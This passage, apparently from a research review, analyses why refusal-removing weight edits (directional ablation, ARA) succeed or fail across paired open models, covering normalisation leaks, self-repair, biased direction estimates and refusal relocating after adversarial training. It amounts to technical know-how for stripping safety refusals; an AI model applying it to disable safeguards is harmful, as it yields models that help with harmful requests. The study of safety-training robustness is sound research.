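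The leak explains little of the OLMo result, because the correction narrowed the gap between the two models only from 61.4 to 57.0 points. Young did not correct the other two direction-based methods, so the leak could explain more of their increases. Young also checked the correction only in the weights and did not measure how much of the direction still reached the residual stream while the models ran.

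### Compensation by later layers

An edit can also remove exactly what it was meant to and still fail because later layers make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied it in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model that completed factual sentences, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer (a layer that moves information between tokens) with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the model's preferred answer.

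In the paper's examples, one later attention layer contributed much more than before, while the others hardly changed. Some late layers that normally suppress the preferred answer also suppressed it less. On average, the compensation was partial. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so it did not learn to compensate from dropout.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that models partly compensate for the removal of many attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. This self-repair occurred even for heads in the last layer of one model, where no later layer could compensate. They attributed part of the effect to the final normalisation, which scales up what remains in the residual stream when removing a head makes the stream smaller.

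The most recent work disputes that layers react to the damage at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength λ of that signal, from 1 (normal) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed), and found that another neuron's contribution to the verdict usually followed a straight line:

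contribution = b + γλ

A neuron with a negative γ is a counterweight, meaning that it opposes the main signal even in the intact model. Suppose the main signal contributes 5, and a counterweight has b = 0.5 and γ = −2. The counterweight contributes −1.5 normally and +0.5 once the signal is removed. The total therefore falls from 3.5 to 0.5, a drop of 3 instead of 5, although the counterweight follows the same linear rule throughout. Of 81 neurons and similar units downstream of the main signal, 68 followed a rule of this kind, and 52 of those were counterweights. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that the team checked.

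None of these experiments involved refusal, and they removed individual components, whereas directional ablation removes a direction from many layers at once. If the edit also fully covers the later layers, those layers can't write the removed direction again, so they would have to restore refusal along another direction or through the normalisation leak.

If a newer model resists the edit because of self-repair, the contribution of its later layers to refusal should rise more after the edit than it does in the model's predecessor. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, the counterweights should be visible before any edit and partly predictable from the weights. Young did not measure self-repair in the ten models, so there is no evidence on whether it has grown stronger between releases.

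### A poor estimate of the direction

Editors usually compare harmful prompts, on subjects such as hacking or weapons, with harmless prompts on everyday subjects, so the difference in means includes the change of topic as well as the refusal. Suppose the first coordinate controls refusal, the second records the topic, and the averages differ by (3, 4). The estimated direction is then (0.6, 0.8). After the edit, a matrix that used to write a refusal signal of (1, 0) writes (0.64, −0.48), so nearly two thirds of the refusal signal remains. DDO creates this kind of error on purpose, but it can also happen by accident.

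In *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, Petrov (2026) found that directions estimated on Qwen3.5 2B using harmless prompts on the same topics as the harmful ones removed at most one of ten refusals, while those estimated using general prompts could remove all ten. This result contradicts the account above, on which topic-matched prompts should produce a better direction.

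According to Petrov, matching the topics cancels most of the difference and leaves a vector too small to have an effect. This explanation would not apply to the standard edit, which rescales the difference to length 1 before using it. A small difference could still give a worse estimate of the direction, because random variation between prompts makes up more of it. The test used only one small model and ten prompts per edit, so the result mainly shows that cleaner prompts don't guarantee a better edit.

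Factors other than topic can also distort the estimate. On Gemma 4, the plain difference-in-means edit left refusal at 98% or more on the practice prompts in every version with a KL divergence below 3, thirty times the study's limit. Young cites reports of a similar failure on Gemma 3, where a few coordinates with very large values dominated the estimate. The plain edit had at least some effect on Gemma 2, and Gemma 4's unusually large gains don't explain this difference because Gemma 2 has some too. ARA left Gemma 4 with almost no refusals, so the plain edit more likely failed because of a bad estimate than because the model's refusal is hard to remove.

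The evidence is mixed for Olmo 3.1. Young used the same prompts for every model, so different prompts can't explain the OLMo result, although the same prompts might give a worse estimate of the direction on one model than on another. The refined method, which uses a cleaned-up version of the direction, left far fewer refusals than the plain method on OLMo 2 but hardly any fewer on Olmo 3.1. Either the clean-up didn't remove the error in Olmo 3.1's estimate, or the estimate was not the main problem. Nobody has measured how much of the estimated direction in either model reflects the topic of the prompts.

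An edit can also fail because the search, by chance, didn't find a good one. Young repeated all ten searches on the small Qwen pair with a different random seed. Residual refusal changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2, and the newer model's 14.2-point increase under ARA disappeared. The main pairs had only one search per edit, so an apparent failure there may be partly due to chance.

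### Refusal that moves to another layer

Safety training might move the part of a model that controls refusal, so an edit aimed at the usual place would miss it. In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) followed Mistral 7B through 500 steps of R2D2, the defence that keeps generating new jailbreaks during training. At several points they looked for the direction that best controlled refusal without greatly changing answers to harmless prompts. It was in a late layer up to step 100 and in the first layer by step 250.

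Refusal didn't spread across more dimensions in the process. The effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of vectors fills, stayed near 1.24, close to the minimum of 1.

The best direction's move to an early layer also did not make the model more robust. Up to step 100, no jailbreak in a fixed set succeeded, but the model also refused every harmless prompt in an over-refusal test. By step 500, after the move, 25% of those jailbreaks succeeded, as did 61.3% of the new ones the team generated for that version of the model. Ordinary fine-tuning moved the best direction to an early layer sooner, by step 50, and left the model much easier to jailbreak.

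The new location also gives less control over refusal than the old one, with a score of about 0.20 compared with about 0.97 before. When Lan and colleagues removed the three main directions there at step 500, the model refused more, and over-refusal rose from 22.8% to 96.8%. The early-layer direction was the best that met their limit on side effects, which doesn't mean that all of refusal had moved there.

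Other training leaves refusal at the same layer. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared an ordinary Llama 2 7B with a version trained by LAT, which disturbs a model's activations during training. Directional ablation worked best at the same layer in both. In the LAT model, two components accounted for about 74% of the variation in the difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts, up from 54% in the ordinary model. After ablation with each model's own direction, the LAT model still refused 16.9% of the time and the ordinary one 20.4%, a gap small enough to be chance. The LAT model resisted ablation better only when the direction came from the ordinary model.

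Even if refusal moves to a different layer, the original direction may still be useful there. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can change the layer where the refusal direction appears. To restore safety in a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on medical data, its researchers added the original model's direction at the layer where refusal now appeared.

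A change in where refusal is controlled should therefore cause problems mainly for an edit that reuses an old location. Young searched for a suitable edit on each model separately, so a simple move should not have made the searches fail unless refusal had moved outside the range they covered. Nobody has traced where refusal is controlled in both OLMo models.

### Other differences between the paired models

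The models in each pair differ in more than their safety training, as the table shows.

| Pair | Layers, older → newer | Main change in attention | Newer model accepts images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 64 → 64 | Adds linear attention | Yes |
| Gemma | 46 → 60 | None listed | Yes |
| OLMo | 64 → 64 | Adds sliding-window attention | No |
| Mistral Small | 56 → 40 | None listed | Yes |
| Small Qwen pair | 28 → 32 | Adds linear attention | Yes |

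The newer Qwen models alternate between full attention, which lets each token draw on every earlier token, and linear attention, which carries earlier text forward in a compressed summary. This hybrid design does not protect a model by itself, since Petrov's successful edits were on a hybrid. Edits might still work less well on hybrids if refusal depended on full attention, but Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, found a shared representation of refusal in models with attention, models without it, and a hybrid. They mapped a refusal direction from one kind of model into another and removed it there, which made the second model answer harmful requests, though the effect was weaker at the hybrid's attention layers.

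More layers would give a model more opportunities for self-repair, but the two OLMo models have the same number. Olmo 3.1 doesn't take image input, so that can't explain the difference between them either. Olmo 3.1 does add sliding-window attention, which limits three quarters of its layers to the last 4,096 tokens. Young's tests stopped each answer at 512 tokens, so most conversations probably fitted inside that window. The window could still have affected what the model learned in training.

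Post-training is a more plausible cause. Nguyen and colleagues showed that the post-training method can change how a model computes refusal. They also cite evidence that as few as 5% of neurons can account for more than 90% of the causal effect on safety. If a method spread that effect across more neurons, a narrow edit should leave more refusals. Young points to research in which preference optimisation left a model's ability to produce toxic text intact and taught the model to bypass it. How much of such a bypass an edit undoes may depend on how training created it. Young did not examine the mechanism in either OLMo model.

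### Which explanations remain for Olmo 3.1

Normalisation is not the main reason for the increase under the refined edit, and the two OLMo models don't differ in depth or image input. Relocation alone is unlikely to be the reason, because Young searched each model afresh. A worse estimate of the direction, stronger self-repair and a change in how post-training produced refusal all remain possible. One such change would be the more varied refusal openings that Labunets studied in a smaller OLMo model.

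ARA's success on both models doesn't show which explanation is correct. ARA would avoid a bad estimate, but it can also change many parts of a layer's output at once, so it might just as well overcome refusal spread over several directions, or some of the compensation by later layers.

Researchers could test when the extra resistance arises by applying the same edits to checkpoints saved after each stage of Olmo 3.1's post-training. If the resistance appeared only after one stage, that would suggest the training in that stage caused it, and researchers could compare the direction estimates and later-layer responses just before and after that stage. If it was already there after the first stage, they could examine the fine-tuning examples and the architecture.
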